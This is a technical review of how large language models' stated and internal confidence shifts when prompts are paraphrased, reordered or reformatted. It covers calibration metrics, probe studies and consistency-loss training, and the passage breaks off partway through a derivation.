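# Training large language models for stable confidence across paraphrased and reformatted prompts

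## What stable confidence means

Given a prompt, a large language model assigns a probability to every possible next token (a word or a piece of one) and builds its answer token by token. People who rely on the answers often also want a confidence, which is an estimate from 0 to 1 of how likely the answer is to be correct. If the confidence were trustworthy, a hospital could act on answers above some threshold and pass the rest to a doctor.

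That arrangement fails if the number depends on how the question is phrased, as it often does at present. *Measurement Validity and Representation Dynamics of Confidence Signals in Large Language Models* (Ghosh, Kumar and Garg, 2026) reports that when five models were asked for their confidence in three formats, the scores barely correlated. Stable confidence is confidence that stays the same when the wording changes but the meaning does not. Much of the research measures whether the answer stays the same, which is a related but separate property.

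### One question, four wordings

The table shows how an imaginary model might respond to four prompts with the same meaning. The original is an invented quiz question, "What is the capital of Kazakhstan?", with the options (A) Almaty, (B) Astana, (C) Bishkek and (D) Tashkent.

| Wording | Part that changes | Model's answer | Confidence in that answer | Confidence in Astana |
|---|---|---|---|---|
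| Original | none | Astana | 0.8 | 0.8 |
| Paraphrase: "Which city is Kazakhstan's capital?" | the question | Astana | 0.9 | 0.9 |
| Reordered: (A) Astana, (B) Tashkent, (C) Almaty, (D) Bishkek | the option list | Almaty | 0.8 | 0.1 |
| Another template: "Exam item 1. Reply with one letter." | the text around the question | Astana | 0.7 | 0.7 |

Almaty was the capital until 1997, so the mistake is understandable. Each row is a *wording* of the question. A paraphrase changes the words of the question. Reordering the options keeps every word but moves Astana from B to A. A *template* is the fixed text and layout around a question, and changing it leaves the question and options the same. The *elicitation prompt*, which is the instruction to the model to state its confidence, can also vary.

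### How to read confidence from a model

The simplest way to measure a model's confidence is to ask for it. *Verbalized confidence* is a number or phrase that the model writes out. In *Just Ask for Calibration*, Tian, Mitchell and colleagues (2023) compared prompts that request the answer and its probability together with prompts that request the probability in a second round. They also let models choose from phrases such as "Almost certain", which they converted to numbers using a survey of 123 people. The method works on any chatbot, though the reply has to contain a number that software can extract. The numbers also tend to bunch near the top of the scale, a pattern known as *saturation*. In the 0-to-100 format used by Ghosh and colleagues, 13,121 of 15,000 replies were 90 or higher.

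*Token-probability confidence* comes from the probabilities the model gives to answer tokens. *How Can We Know When Language Models Know?* (Jiang, Araki and colleagues, 2020) used an early version that divided the probability of each candidate answer's text by the total for all candidates. If Astana gets 0.40 and the other three cities 0.10 between them, confidence in Astana is 0.40 / 0.50 = 0.8. The weakness is that the same answer can be worded in different ways. In one of the paper's examples, the correct answer, "devoted", had a probability of 0.04, while the synonym "dedicated" had 0.94.

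Kadavath, Conerly and colleagues (2022), in *Language Models (Mostly) Know What They Know*, avoided this by listing the options in the prompt and reading only the probability of each option's letter, which has no synonyms. This kind of confidence depends heavily on the order of the options, because each letter is tied to a position in the list.

For questions without options, Kadavath and colleagues used a measure called P(True). The model first answers the question. A new prompt then shows the question with the proposed answer and asks whether that answer is (A) True or (B) False. The probability of the "True" option is the confidence. Meyer, Rossi and colleagues (2026) later used the same name for a different measure in *An Analysis of Training-Free Self-Reported Confidence in Language Models*. They had no access to token probabilities, and their "P(True)" is a number that the model reports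 in a second call, which this report classes as verbalized confidence.

The last method is to ask the same question repeatedly, with some randomness in the choice of tokens, and take the share of samples that agree. Tian and colleagues drew ten samples per question. Meyer and colleagues drew three extra samples and took the share that matched the original answer, which can only be 0, 1/3, 2/3 or 1.

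These readings are not interchangeable. Ghosh and colleagues found a rank correlation of only 0.086 between verbalized confidence and their other signals, including sample agreement. *What Single-Prompt Accuracy Misses* (2026) reports average verbalized confidence 25 to 60 percentage points higher than average token-probability confidence on the same items. The readings are also sensitive to different changes. Reordering the options directly affects option-letter probabilities, but a P(True) prompt doesn't list the cities, so reordering them can affect P(True) only through the model's earlier answer. A verbalized number can also change with the prompt used to elicit it. Sample agreement shifts with any change that makes the model's answers more or less varied.

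### Scoring confidence against correctness

*Calibration* is the match between confidence and accuracy: of the answers given 70% confidence, 70% are correct. Guo, Pleiss and colleagues (2017), in *On Calibration of Modern Neural Networks*, write perfect calibration as

$$P(\hat{Y} = Y \mid \hat{P} = p) = p \quad \text{for every } p \text{ from 0 to 1,}$$

where $\hat{Y}$ is the model's answer, $Y$ the correct one and $\hat{P}$ the confidence. It is a property of a batch of answers; one answer on its own cannot have it or lack it. Here is an invented batch of ten.

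| Answer | Confidence | Correct? | Squared error |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.9 | yes | 0.01 |
| 2 | 0.9 | yes | 0.01 |
| 3 | 0.9 | yes | 0.01 |
| 4 | 0.9 | no | 0.81 |
| 5 | 0.7 | yes | 0.09 |
| 6 | 0.7 | yes | 0.09 |
| 7 | 0.7 | no | 0.49 |
| 8 | 0.4 | yes | 0.36 |
| 9 | 0.4 | no | 0.16 |
| 10 | 0.4 | no | 0.16 |

*Expected calibration error* (ECE) is the average gap between confidence and accuracy across groups of answers with similar confidence, weighted by group size. The four answers at 0.9 have an accuracy of 0.75, a gap of 0.15. The three at 0.7 have an accuracy of 0.667 (gap 0.033), and the three at 0.4 have an accuracy of 0.333 (gap 0.067). So ECE = 0.4 × 0.15 + 0.3 × 0.033 + 0.3 × 0.067 = 0.09. Tian and colleagues measured an ECE of 0.068 when gpt-3.5-turbo gave its answer and confidence together on trivia questions, and 0.131 when it gave its confidence in a second round.

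ECE depends on how answers are grouped, so figures from different papers need to be compared with some care. Guo and colleagues divide the confidence scale into intervals of equal width, while Kadavath and colleagues use ten groups with equal numbers of answers. Ghosh and colleagues report an ECE of 0.050 with fifteen groups and 0.034 with ten for the same set of scores. A deeper flaw is that a model that gave each of the ten answers described above a confidence of 0.6 would have an ECE of exactly zero.

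The *Brier score* is the mean squared difference between confidence and correctness, with correctness counted as 1 or 0. The last column adds up to 2.19, so the score is 0.219; lower is better. It is a *proper scoring rule*, which means that its expected value is best when the stated probability is the true one. This takes one line to check. If an answer has a true chance $q$ of being correct and the model states $p$, the expected penalty is

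$$q(1-p)^2 + (1-q)p^2 = (p-q)^2 + q(1-q).$$

Nothing the model states can alter the second term, and the first is zero only at $p = q$. ECE gives no such guarantee.

*Discrimination* is a separate property, the extent to which correct answers get higher confidence than wrong ones. The usual measure is AUROC (the area under the receiver operating characteristic curve), the chance that a randomly chosen correct answer has higher confidence than a randomly chosen wrong one, with ties counted as half. The batch has six correct and four wrong answers, which make 24 pairs. The correct answer has higher confidence in 13 pairs and ties in 7, so AUROC = (13 + 3.5) / 24 = 0.69. Guessing would give 0.5. AUROC depends only on how confidence ranks the answers, so halving every confidence in the table would leave it at 0.69 but make calibration much worse.

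### Consistency, with the answer fixed or fresh

*Confidence consistency* is how little a model's confidence changes across wordings of the same question. The natural measure is the standard deviation of confidence across each question's wordings, averaged over questions. Unlike ECE and the Brier score, it compares wordings with one another and requires no answer key.

But the spread depends on which confidence is measured. In the Kazakhstan example, the model's confidence in whatever it answered was 0.8, 0.9, 0.8 and 0.7, a standard deviation of 0.07. Its confidence in Astana was 0.8, 0.9, 0.1 and 0.7, a standard deviation of 0.31. The model looks steady by the first measure, even though it gave two cities 0.8 each on different prompts and at most one of them can be the capital.

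The two figures correspond to two different requirements. A *fixed-answer* test keeps the answer the same and checks whether confidence in it changes. Meyer and colleagues kept each question and its original answer, then asked for the probability that the answer was correct and, separately, the probability that it was incorrect. They subtracted the second probability from one to compare it with the first. The confidence prompt in *Causal Evidence that Language Models use Confidence to Drive Behavior* (2026) would also work as a fixed-answer test, because it shows the model its earlier answer and requests only a confidence class, from "No chance" to "Almost certain". The phrasing of a question does not affect whether Astana is the capital, so there is no good reason for confidence to change in a fixed-answer test.

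A *fresh-answer* test lets the model answer anew under each wording and compares its confidence in whatever it says. Here movement can be perfectly proper. If a clumsy template leads the model to a worse answer, lower confidence in that answer is what a user would want, and training that forced the two numbers together would do harm. The situation is common: Faghih, Cheng and colleagues (2026), in *Same Question, Different Answers*, tested 13 models and found that for many questions the answers alternate between correct and incorrect as the phrasing changes. (That result concerns answers and not confidence.)

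*Large Language Model Failures from Hallucination to Homogenization* (Hu, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) distinguishes confidence, a score $s(x,a)$ for a question $x$ and one specific answer $a$, from uncertainty, the dispersion of the model's beliefs over all possible answers to $x$. A fixed-answer test tracks $s(x,a)$. A switch in the model's answer from Astana to Almaty is closer to evidence about uncertainty, and can be treated as information about the question instead of noise to remove.

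Some measures fall in between. *Calibration Is Not Enough* (Xia, Ulmer and colleagues, 2026) varies only the instruction, using ten variants such as "answer the question" and "provide an answer to the question". The model answers under each wording, but the paper keeps only the wordings whose answers match the default prompt's answer in meaning. Its robustness score is one minus the average standard deviation of confidence across those that remain. In the Kazakhstan example, this would drop the reordered wording and leave 0.8, 0.9 and 0.7, a robustness of 0.92. The filter makes the comparison clean, but it discards the cases in which the wording did the most damage. The paper also measures *sensitivity*, which is high when confidence changes between answers that differ in meaning, so a model that gives 0.8 to everything scores well on robustness but poorly on sensitivity.

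### The training terms

*Fine-tuning* trains an existing model further on a smaller set of examples. It adjusts the model's weights (the numbers that determine its behaviour) to reduce a *loss*, a measure of how far the output is from the desired one. Changing all the weights takes a lot of memory and computation, so many studies use *low-rank adapters* (LoRA), which keep the original weights fixed and add a small trained correction. If $W$ is a 4,096 × 4,096 matrix of weights, the adapted model uses $W + BA$, where $B$ has 16 columns and $A$ has 16 rows, so training adjusts about 131,000 numbers instead of 16.8 million. Sadanandan and Behzadan (2026), in *Mechanistically Guided LoRA Improves Paraphrase Consistency in Medical Vision-Language Models*, adapted a medical model this way by training about 0.10% of its parameters.

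Supervised fine-tuning requires a target text to copy, such as "confidence: 60%", while *reinforcement learning* requires only a score. The model writes an answer and a confidence, a formula such as one minus the squared error turns the result into a reward, and training makes highly rewarded outputs more probable. The model learns only from the confidence values it produces, a drawback that *On the Pitfalls of Verbalized Confidence Priors for Calibrating Large Reasoning Models* (2026) analyses. A model that nearly always writes 95% has little chance to learn that 60% would have received a higher reward.

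To train for agreement one also needs a measure of how far apart two sets of probabilities are. The *Kullback–Leibler (KL) divergence* of $P$ from $Q$ is

$$D_{KL}(P \,\|\, Q) = \sum_i P_i \log \frac{P_i}{Q_i},$$

which is zero when the two are identical. Suppose one wording gives "Yes" 0.8 and "No" 0.2, and a paraphrase gives 0.6 and 0.4. With natural logarithms the divergence is 0.092 in one direction and 0.105 in the other. Sadanandan and Behzadan average the two directions, which yields a symmetric measure (0.098 here). The *Jensen–Shannon divergence* gets symmetry by another route: it compares each distribution with their midpoint, 0.7 and 0.3, and averages the results, for a value of 0.024. It can never exceed log 2, whereas KL becomes infinite if $Q$ rules out something that $P$ allows.

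A *consistency loss* is a training penalty on such differences between a model's outputs for different wordings of the same question. Because identical outputs incur no penalty even when they are useless, training with this loss can lead to *collapse*, where outputs agree because they no longer depend on the question.

Researchers have used these tools in four ways. The first is to train for agreement directly, with a consistency loss over wordings of the same question, usually alongside a term that rewards correct answers. The second is to train for correct confidence on many wordings, using supervised targets or a reward based on a proper scoring rule, so that the confidences agree because each one is correct. The third is to treat disagreement across wordings as a sign of doubt. *Grounded or Guessing?* (2026) describes prompt ensembles that do this by having the model answer a question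 and several paraphrases of it, then using its average confidence as the score. The fourth addresses only the order of answer options, by training on shuffled options or averaging over different orders so that confidence depends on an option's content, not its letter.

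## How far confidence moves when only the wording changes

All four approaches assume that confidence changes when it should stay the same. The size of the change is hard to establish because published measurements range from almost no agreement between wordings to close agreement. Part of this conflict comes from differences in what the researchers changed and which statistic they used. Saturation also contributes, because it makes some of the least informative confidence look the most stable.

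### Three formats and two phrasings

The worst figures come from the three-format comparison by Ghosh and colleagues. They gave five Qwen2.5 models, with 0.5 to 7 billion parameters, 500 questions from each of six sets, three factual and three mathematical, for a total of 15,000 cases. In each case, they asked for the model's confidence in three formats. Format A asked for a whole number from 0 to 100. Format B offered five labels from "CERTAIN" to "NO_IDEA", which the researchers converted to fixed probabilities. Format C let the model answer or pass, with one point for a correct answer, minus two for a wrong one and zero for a pass.

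The researchers decided in advance that a stable signal should have a Spearman correlation of at least 0.60 between any two formats. This statistic is 1 if the questions rank in the same order by confidence in both formats, and about 0 if the rankings are unrelated. The correlation was +0.13 between formats A and B, +0.25 between B and C, and −0.07 between A and C.

Comparing Format C with Format A can also reveal contradictions. In Format C, a model with confidence $p$ has an expected score of $p - 2(1-p) = 3p - 2$ if it answers, which is positive only when $p$ is above 2/3. A model that gives 90 or more in Format A should therefore never pass in Format C, but the models passed on 26.8% of such questions.

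These models are small, and the formats differ in more than wording. Applying the rule in Format C takes some arithmetic, so part of the disagreement may reflect poor reasoning about the rule rather than unstable confidence. Also, most Format A replies were 90 or above, so they barely ranked the questions and left little ordering to compare with the other formats.

*Look It Up* (Kale, 2026) tested a far smaller change in wording on far more capable models. GPT-5 and Claude Sonnet 4.6 answered the same 100 factual questions under two instructions, one to rate their confidence in the answer between 0 and 1 and the other to accompany the answer with a confidence score on the same scale. The Pearson correlation between the two sets of scores, which would be 1 if they lay on a rising straight line, was 0.85 for GPT-5 and 0.88 for Claude. With web search available, it was 0.84 and 0.86.

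These correlations are only slightly reassuring. The questions and the scale stayed the same, and only a phrase in the elicitation prompt changed. Yet squaring the correlations gives 0.71 to 0.77, so about a quarter of the variation in one set of scores is unexplained by the other. Pearson correlation also ignores uniform shifts, so it would be the same if one phrasing had raised every confidence by 0.1. And a handful of questions with very low confidence under both phrasings can produce a high correlation even if the remaining scores hardly agree. OpenAI and Anthropic have since released stronger models, and it is unclear whether the result carries over to them.

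The two studies differ in their models, the size of the change and the statistic, so we can't tell from them which difference accounts for the gap. *What Single-Prompt Accuracy Misses* reports a result that falls in between. Its main elicitation prompt requested a decimal from 0 to 1, and a second prompt requested a percentage in a different style. On MMLU-Pro, a hard multiple-choice test, all five models (3 to 8 billion parameters) were heavily overconfident under both prompts, and for four of them the average overconfidence shifted by less than 0.10. So a small model's average confidence can stay about the same when the scale changes. This is compatible with the near-zero correlations from Ghosh and colleagues, because an average can stay the same while the order of the individual scores changes.

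### Why saturated confidence looks stable

Suppose two imaginary models answer four questions, each in two wordings, and give these confidences in percent.

| Model and wording | Q1 | Q2 | Q3 | Q4 | Average movement | Pearson correlation |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Saturated model, wording 1 | 95 | 96 | 95 | 94 | | |
| Saturated model, wording 2 | 95 | 94 | 96 | 95 | 1 point | −0.50 |
| Varied model, wording 1 | 20 | 50 | 70 | 90 | | |
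| Varied model, wording 2 | 30 | 40 | 80 | 80 | 10 points | 0.92 |

The saturated model's confidence moves a tenth as much on average as the varied model's, but its scores correlate much less across the two wordings because the tiny differences between them are noise. Its scores are almost no help in deciding which answers to check under either wording, whereas the varied model's scores separate Q1 from Q4 under both. A measure of movement alone cannot distinguish a model with stable confidence specific to each question from one that gives 95% for every question.

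Matta, Naphade and Zou (2026), in *Rethinking Uncertainty Evaluation in Large Language Models*, observed this effect in a real model. They propose a set of tests, called C1, for whether confidences obey the rules of probability, stay stable when the question or answer is reworded, and track correctness. They argue for the rewording test on the grounds that a belief is about the world, so it should depend on a question's meaning and not its wording. Their main experiments compared verbalized confidence, P(True) and agreement among 16 sampled answers, using a 30-billion-parameter Qwen reasoning model.

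The rewording test used 1,500 facts from ParaRel, a collection that expresses each fact through several sentence templates, with two phrasings per fact. The model answered anew under each phrasing, so the two confidence values could belong to different answers. Each value was the highest confidence among 16 sampled answers, and the test averaged the absolute difference between the two. Verbalized confidence and P(True), which were both saturated, moved by 0.025, while sample agreement moved by 0.163.

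Other results from the same model show that the saturated readings' more than sixfold advantage in consistency is misleading. On SimpleQA, a set of short factual questions, the researchers added up the model's confidence in each of its different answers to a question. The total should be 1, since only one answer can be right. It was off by 5.1 on average for verbalized confidence and by 4.1 for P(True), so the model was giving near-certainty to five or six incompatible answers at once. The AUROC was 0.56 for verbalized confidence and 0.60 for P(True), barely above guessing, compared with 0.83 for sample agreement.

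The same ceiling helps saturated confidence scores pass a test of logical consistency, because scores close to 1 have little room to exceed one another. A model is at most as likely to answer a two-step question correctly as it is to answer the second step with the first already solved, so its confidence in the full question should not be higher. Verbalized confidence broke this rule on only 4.9% of questions, compared with 31.0% for sample agreement.

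Sample agreement also varies when the wording stays the same. If each of 16 samples has a 0.6 chance of matching the model's most likely answer, agreement will differ by about 0.14 on average between two runs of the same prompt. At a 0.9 chance, the difference is about 0.08. A good part of the 0.163 could therefore be sampling noise, and running each phrasing twice would show how much. Matta and colleagues have some evidence that noise is not the whole explanation. When they went from 4 samples to 16 in a comparison of six models, which should roughly halve the noise, the variation across phrasings rose from 0.438 to 0.508.

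They also ran the rewording test on nine other models, with a smaller sample of 35 facts and 214 prompts. These figures measure the spread across all phrasings of a fact, about six on average, so they are naturally larger than the difference between two phrasings.

| Model | Spread of verbalized confidence | Spread of sample agreement |
|---|---|---|
| Llama-3.2-1B | 0.207 | 0.252 |
| Llama-3.2-3B | 0.545 | 0.280 |
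| Llama-3-8B | 0.314 | 0.498 |
| Llama-3.3-70B | 0.642 | 0.625 |
| Gemma-3n-E4B | 0.123 | 0.677 |
| Gemma-3-27B | 0.170 | 0.541 |
| Gemini-2.5-Flash-Lite | 0.287 | 0.584 |
| Qwen3-14B | 0.363 | 0.522 |
| DeepSeek-R1-32B | 0.311 | 0.323 |

Verbalized confidence is not steady in general. For Llama-3.3-70B, rephrasing a fact moved stated confidence by nearly two-thirds of the scale. The two steadiest models, both Gemma, also had the worst calibration error on SimpleQA, 0.944 out of a maximum of 1, which means they were almost always wrong and almost always certain. Llama-3.3-70B, the least steady, had a lower error of 0.431.

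Confidence can also bunch at the bottom of the scale. Llama-3.2-1B got none of the SimpleQA questions right but had a calibration error of only 0.074, so nearly all its confidences must have been close to zero. Llama-3.2-3B also got none right and had an error of zero, yet its verbalized confidence moved by 0.545 on ParaRel. A model whose confidence is saturated on one set of questions may therefore vary widely on another.

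Neither model size nor explicit reasoning clearly makes confidence more stable when the wording changes. The paper contradicts itself on size, reporting in one passage that smaller models are more sensitive to rewording and in another that sensitivity grows with size within the Llama family. The Llama results for sample agreement support the second claim. Adding the instruction "Let's think step by step" to Llama-3-8B reduced its calibration error from 0.271 to 0.212 but barely changed the spread of sample agreement, which went from 0.498 to 0.488.

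Saturated confidence can also look well calibrated, at least after rescaling. Ghosh and colleagues rescaled the label-based confidence from Format B and found that it never exceeded 0.50 in nine of ten question groups, on a sample with 28% accuracy. Its ECE was 0.033, lower than the 0.068 for sample agreement, but its Brier score was worse (0.171 against 0.147) because scores that cluster around the average accuracy do little to separate right answers from wrong ones.

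### Changes around the question

The wordings that matter in practice include text that software adds without the user seeing it, such as the chat template, a set of markers that labels which text is the user's message and which is the assistant's reply. *Large Language Models Are Overconfident in Their Own Responses* (Sanz-Guerrero, Mager and von der Wense, 2026) tested six open models from the Llama 3.1, Qwen3 and Gemma 3 families, with 4 to 70 billion parameters, on MMLU, a multiple-choice test that covers 57 subjects. The paper compared instruction-tuned models, which developers have trained to follow requests, with and without the template.

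The template raised the ECE of option-letter probabilities in all six models, by 0.2 to 4.9 percentage points, with an average of 2.7. Instruction tuning had a much larger effect, 13.1 points. For P(True), the template made calibration worse in three models and better in three. When models stated their confidence as a percentage, the template worsened calibration in four, improved it in one and left it unchanged in one. These changes were large, with the ECE of Llama 3.1 70B rising from 0.21 to 0.41 and that of Llama 3.1 8B falling from 0.65 to 0.51.

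An average shift of 2.7 points is small compared with the effect of some choices researchers make when computing confidence. In *What Single-Prompt Accuracy Misses*, changing how the answer probabilities were normalised moved ECE by 0.149 on average, more than five times as much, with no change to the model or the prompt. ECE also measures stability only indirectly, because two templates can produce the same ECE and still give every question a different confidence.

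A second experiment by Sanz-Guerrero and colleagues measured confidence directly and was close to an ideal fixed-answer test. They showed the model a question with a proposed answer and asked how confident it was that the answer was correct. The answer appeared either in the assistant's turn, as if the model had given it, or in the user's message. Confidence was higher when the answer was in the assistant's turn, by 15.8 points for P(True), 18.1 for a verbalized percentage and 26.8 for a verbal scale from "very low" to "very high".

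The researchers placed each of the four options in the assistant's turn, whether or not the model would have chosen it, so an answer's position carried no information about its correctness. The gap in confidence therefore can't be defended on the ground that a model has reason to trust an answer it has worked out. The gap in verbalized percentage differed greatly between models, at 1.5 points for Llama 3.1 70B and 35.4 for Qwen3 30B.

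Sometimes rewording a prompt leaves no confidence scores to compare. *What Single-Prompt Accuracy Misses* varied the task prompt in five ways and asked for a numerical confidence score in a follow-up. With one paraphrase of the task, software could extract a number from only 0.2% of Mistral-7B's replies on a sentiment test (SST-2), 0.6% on a news-classification test (AG News) and 4.6% on a test of whether one sentence follows from another (MNLI). The share was also below the paper's 80% threshold on the other two tests. With three other versions of the prompt, Mistral-7B cleared the threshold in 12 of 15 combinations of test and prompt.

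Mistral's extraction rate looked tolerable when averaged over prompts, at 60 to 70%. But if a researcher drops the unreadable replies, the wording that did the most damage is left out of the calculation, and the model's confidence appears steadier than it is. A training method that scores agreement only among readable replies would have the same problem.

Accuracy also changed when the researchers separated the instruction from the text to be classified. On the sentiment and news tests, it fell by 6 to 47 points in all ten combinations of model and test. This result is about accuracy, but it limits how steady fresh-answer confidence should be.

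### Whether a steadier signal lies inside the model

If a model's internal estimate of whether its answer is right stays stable, and only the confidence it states changes with the wording, training only needs to make the stated confidence follow the estimate. If the estimate also shifts with the wording, training has to change the estimate itself. Researchers look for signals of this estimate in the model's *hidden states*, the lists of numbers it computes for every token at every layer.

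In *On the Interplay Between Backtracking and Latent Confidence Directions in Reasoning Models*, Cheng, Sodagar and colleagues (2026) studied three 32-billion-parameter reasoning models (Qwen 3, Olmo 3 and a distilled version of DeepSeek R1). Whenever a model proposed an answer while reasoning, they appended a sentence for it to complete with a confidence from 0 to 9. They then subtracted the average hidden state after low-confidence completions from the average after high-confidence ones. The result is a *direction*, a change in the hidden state associated with higher stated confidence.

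Directions computed from five different datasets had a cosine similarity of at least 0.85 within each model, where 1 means identical and 0 unrelated. The paper also reports that the direction was robust to changing the scale to 1–100 or to "low", "medium" and "high". Subtracting the direction lowered stated confidence by 3.3 to 5.2 points on the 0–9 scale. Adding it raised confidence by only 0.9 to 1.2 points, as expected for models already near the top of the scale.

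This is good evidence that the models have one internal axis for stated confidence rather than a separate one for each scale. It is weaker evidence for stable confidence, because the same question can still fall at different points on that axis when its wording changes. The researchers also sorted cases by the model's stated confidence, not its correctness, so an axis for stated confidence unrelated to accuracy would have passed the same tests.

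Zhao, He and colleagues (2026), in *Wired for Overconfidence*, give some reason to take that possibility seriously. They looked for the *circuit*, or small set of components, that produces inflated verbalized confidence. In Qwen2.5-3B and Llama-3.2-3B, they took questions the model had answered wrongly with high confidence, replaced its answer with the true one, and traced which components accounted for the resulting drop in confidence. Removing fewer than 1% of the connections between components eliminated 74 to 79% of the preference for high confidence scores.

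Any two of the three datasets shared at least eight of the circuit's ten top-ranked components, but this does not establish that the circuit stays the same when the elicitation prompt changes. More important, in tests with substituted answers, the circuit responded to whichever answer the model had committed to, largely regardless of whether that answer was correct, so it does not carry an assessment of the answer. A fixed mechanism that raises confidence for any answer would produce saturation, so the circuit's stability does not help in finding a better signal.

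Overwriting the output of the ten components in Llama with an average value reduced ECE on PopQA, a set of factual questions, from 0.570 to 0.018 and the Brier score from 0.495 to 0.161. A milder intervention, which subtracted half of the overconfidence direction, gave a higher ECE of 0.063 but a better Brier score of 0.146. The answers were the same in both cases, so the heavier intervention must have erased some of the difference between confidence in right and wrong answers.

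*Probes* come closer to a suitable training signal. A probe is a small classifier trained on labelled examples to predict from a model's hidden states whether an answer or statement is correct. In *The Confidence Manifold*, Cho, Wu and colleagues (2026) trained probes on 11 models with 124 million to 14 billion parameters, using TruthfulQA, a set of 817 questions that invite common misconceptions. The probes' AUROC was between 0.80 and 0.97.

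To check whether the probes were responding to an answer's style, the researchers wrote five paraphrases of each answer. The hidden states for paraphrases of the same answer clustered together (F = 17.4, the ratio of between-answer to within-answer variation). The AUROC was 0.926 on paraphrases not used in training.

The F ratio of 17.4 overstates how much more confidence varies between answers than between paraphrases of the same answer. On the usual definition of F, the between-answer part is multiplied by the number of paraphrases, so with five of them the underlying ratio of variances is (17.4 − 1) / 5, or about 3.3 to 1. Wording would then account for nearly a quarter of the total variation. The researchers also paraphrased only the answers, which they supplied instead of letting the model write its own. The questions stayed the same, so the result does not cover the ordinary case in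 which a user rephrases a question.

How much better the internal signal is than the model's reported confidence depends on the questions. For Qwen2-7B on TruthfulQA, a simple classifier on the hidden states had an AUROC of 0.93, compared with 0.48 for P(True). On three ordinary question sets, the two were within about three points of each other, and P(True) was slightly ahead on one. The classifier's advantage seems to be mainly on questions where the model confidently repeats a popular mistake.

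The same paper contains evidence that probes are brittle. A probe trained only on TruthfulQA had an average AUROC of 0.39 to 0.66 on three other question sets, depending on the model. On HaluEval, which arranges its material as a question, a passage and an answer, it scored 0.18 to 0.47, worse than guessing. A probe trained on HaluEval itself did almost perfectly, so the models did encode the information, but in a direction nearly unrelated to the TruthfulQA probe's (cosine 0.08). Training on several datasets together raised the scores of the instruction-tuned models to between 0.73 and 0.91. The failures show that a direction learned from one kind of prompt may not be a general direction for truth. They don't prove that a new template alone would break a probe, because the datasets differ in content as well as layout.

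Ghosh and colleagues used probes to predict, from the hidden state before the model had written anything, whether ten sampled answers would disagree in meaning. On factual questions the probes succeeded from very early layers, around 7% of the way through the network on average. But a classifier based only on which words the question contained did at least as well in 9 of 11 cases. If a probe relies on a question's vocabulary, a paraphrase could change its prediction. On mathematical questions the probes more often beat the word-based classifier, so this concern applies mainly to factual recall.

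Mahaut, Aina and colleagues (2024), in *Factual Confidence of LLMs*, ran the oldest and most direct test of whether an internal score stays stable when a statement is reworded. Using eight Falcon and Mistral models with 7 to 47 billion parameters, they trained probes on true and false statements such as "Victor Hugo was born in France" and "Victor Hugo was born in China". They then paraphrased each statement, keeping about eight versions on average after filtering for equivalent meaning, and applied the probes without retraining.

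Over the whole set, the probes separated true from false statements about equally well whichever paraphrases they received. They also worked fairly well on French and Polish translations, although they were trained only on English. For the larger models, facts' scores in different languages had rank correlations above 0.7.

The results for individual facts were different. Many facts had nearly the same score in every paraphrase, but for many others the standard deviation was large, up to 0.5. That is about the maximum for a score between 0 and 1, and it means that half of the paraphrases scored near "certainly true" and half near "certainly false". The two findings are compatible because errors on individual facts can cancel out across thousands of facts, so that each set of paraphrases contains a similar number of misjudged statements even though the statements themselves differ.

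The models are old, and the unstable scores could come from the probe rather than the model. Still, this is evidence against the idea that a model has a fixed internal confidence score that its output distorts. If a model were trained to report its internal score, its reports would also be unstable for facts whose scores change with the wording. A score averaged over several paraphrases would be a safer training target than a score from one, provided that the errors differ between wordings.

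## Training a model to agree with itself

The most direct way to make confidence stable is to penalise changes in it during training. Matta and colleagues write their principle that confidence should depend on meaning, not wording, as an equation. If $x$ and $x'$ are two phrasings of the same question, confidence in any given answer $y$ should satisfy

$$c(x, y) = c(x', y).$$

Because the correct answer appears nowhere in the equation, a training program can enforce it on questions that have no answer key.

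Zhou, He and colleagues (2022) point out in *Prompt Consistency for Zero-Shot Task Generalization* that writing several prompts for a task takes far less work than labelling examples, and that a public collection already has thousands of prompts for hundreds of datasets. The benefit of their method levelled off at about four prompts. On the two datasets where they varied the number of unlabelled examples, ten were enough to raise accuracy substantially.

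Most methods of this kind compare the probabilities that a model gives to a fixed list of answers under different wordings. Each answer's probability has to match across wordings, so these methods train token-probability confidence even when the researchers only want steadier answers, though the studies mostly measured answers.

### Pulling every wording toward the average

The idea grew out of work on ParaRel, the collection of paraphrased facts that Matta and colleagues used for their rewording test. Elazar and colleagues, who built ParaRel in 2021, penalised the KL divergence, in both directions, between a model's predictions for two phrasings of a fact. According to Zhou and colleagues, Elazar's team also kept a supervised version of the model's original training objective, which proved important.

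Zhou and colleagues dropped the supervision. Their method, *swarm distillation*, builds on distillation, which trains a "student" model to reproduce the output probabilities of a "teacher". In swarm distillation one model has both roles, as the teacher under one wording and the student under another. The loss is

$$\mathcal{L} = -\,\mathbb{E}_{x}\,\mathbb{E}_{i,j}\Big[\sum_{y} \hat q_i(y \mid x)\,\log p_j(y \mid x)\Big],$$

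where $x$ is an unlabelled example, $i$ and $j$ are two randomly chosen wordings, and $y$ runs over the possible answers. $p_j$ is the probability the model gives to an answer under wording $j$, and $\hat q_i$ is its distribution under wording $i$, rescaled to add up to 1.

The hat marks a *stopped gradient*. The weight update treats $\hat q_i$ as fixed, so it moves the model's output for wording $j$ toward its output for wording $i$, not the reverse. The roles may be swapped on another draw. Stopping the gradient on one side makes collapse less likely but does not rule it out.

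Zhou and colleagues started from T0, a 3-billion-parameter model that other researchers had fine-tuned on many tasks written as prompts. They tested it on 11 datasets, averaging its predictions over all the prompts for each one. Accuracy rose on nine of them. It rose most on RTE, which asks whether one sentence follows from another, from 64.6% to 75.2%, and fell most on WSC, a test of what a pronoun refers to, from 69.2% to 58.3%. The researchers attribute the WSC loss to their rule for when to stop training. An 11-billion-parameter version of T0 improved on all four datasets they tried. On HellaSwag, which asks for the best ending to a passage, its accuracy rose from 34.4% to 45.0%.

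They also tuned the training settings on RTE, so the gain there probably overstates the method's benefit. To help separate the effect of agreement from that of extra training, a control experiment trained the model on each wording using only its predictions for that same wording. This produced 0.3 of the 10.6 points gained on RTE, but 4.7 of the 6.4 points that the smaller model gained on HellaSwag. Learning from other wordings therefore mattered much more on RTE than on HellaSwag. The answers also became more consistent on average, with Fleiss' kappa, a measure of agreement beyond chance, rising from 0.384 to 0.440.

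What does the loss do to confidence? Hejabi, Rahmati and colleagues (2025), in *Flip-Flop Consistency*, prove a result that answers this. Suppose $K$ wordings with distributions $q_1, \dots, q_K$ all act as teachers for wording $j$, and let $\bar q$ be their average. Then

$$\frac{1}{K}\sum_{i=1}^{K} D_{KL}(q_i \,\|\, p_j) = D_{KL}(\bar q \,\|\, p_j) + \frac{1}{K}\sum_{i=1}^{K} D_{KL}(q_i \,\|\, \bar q).$$

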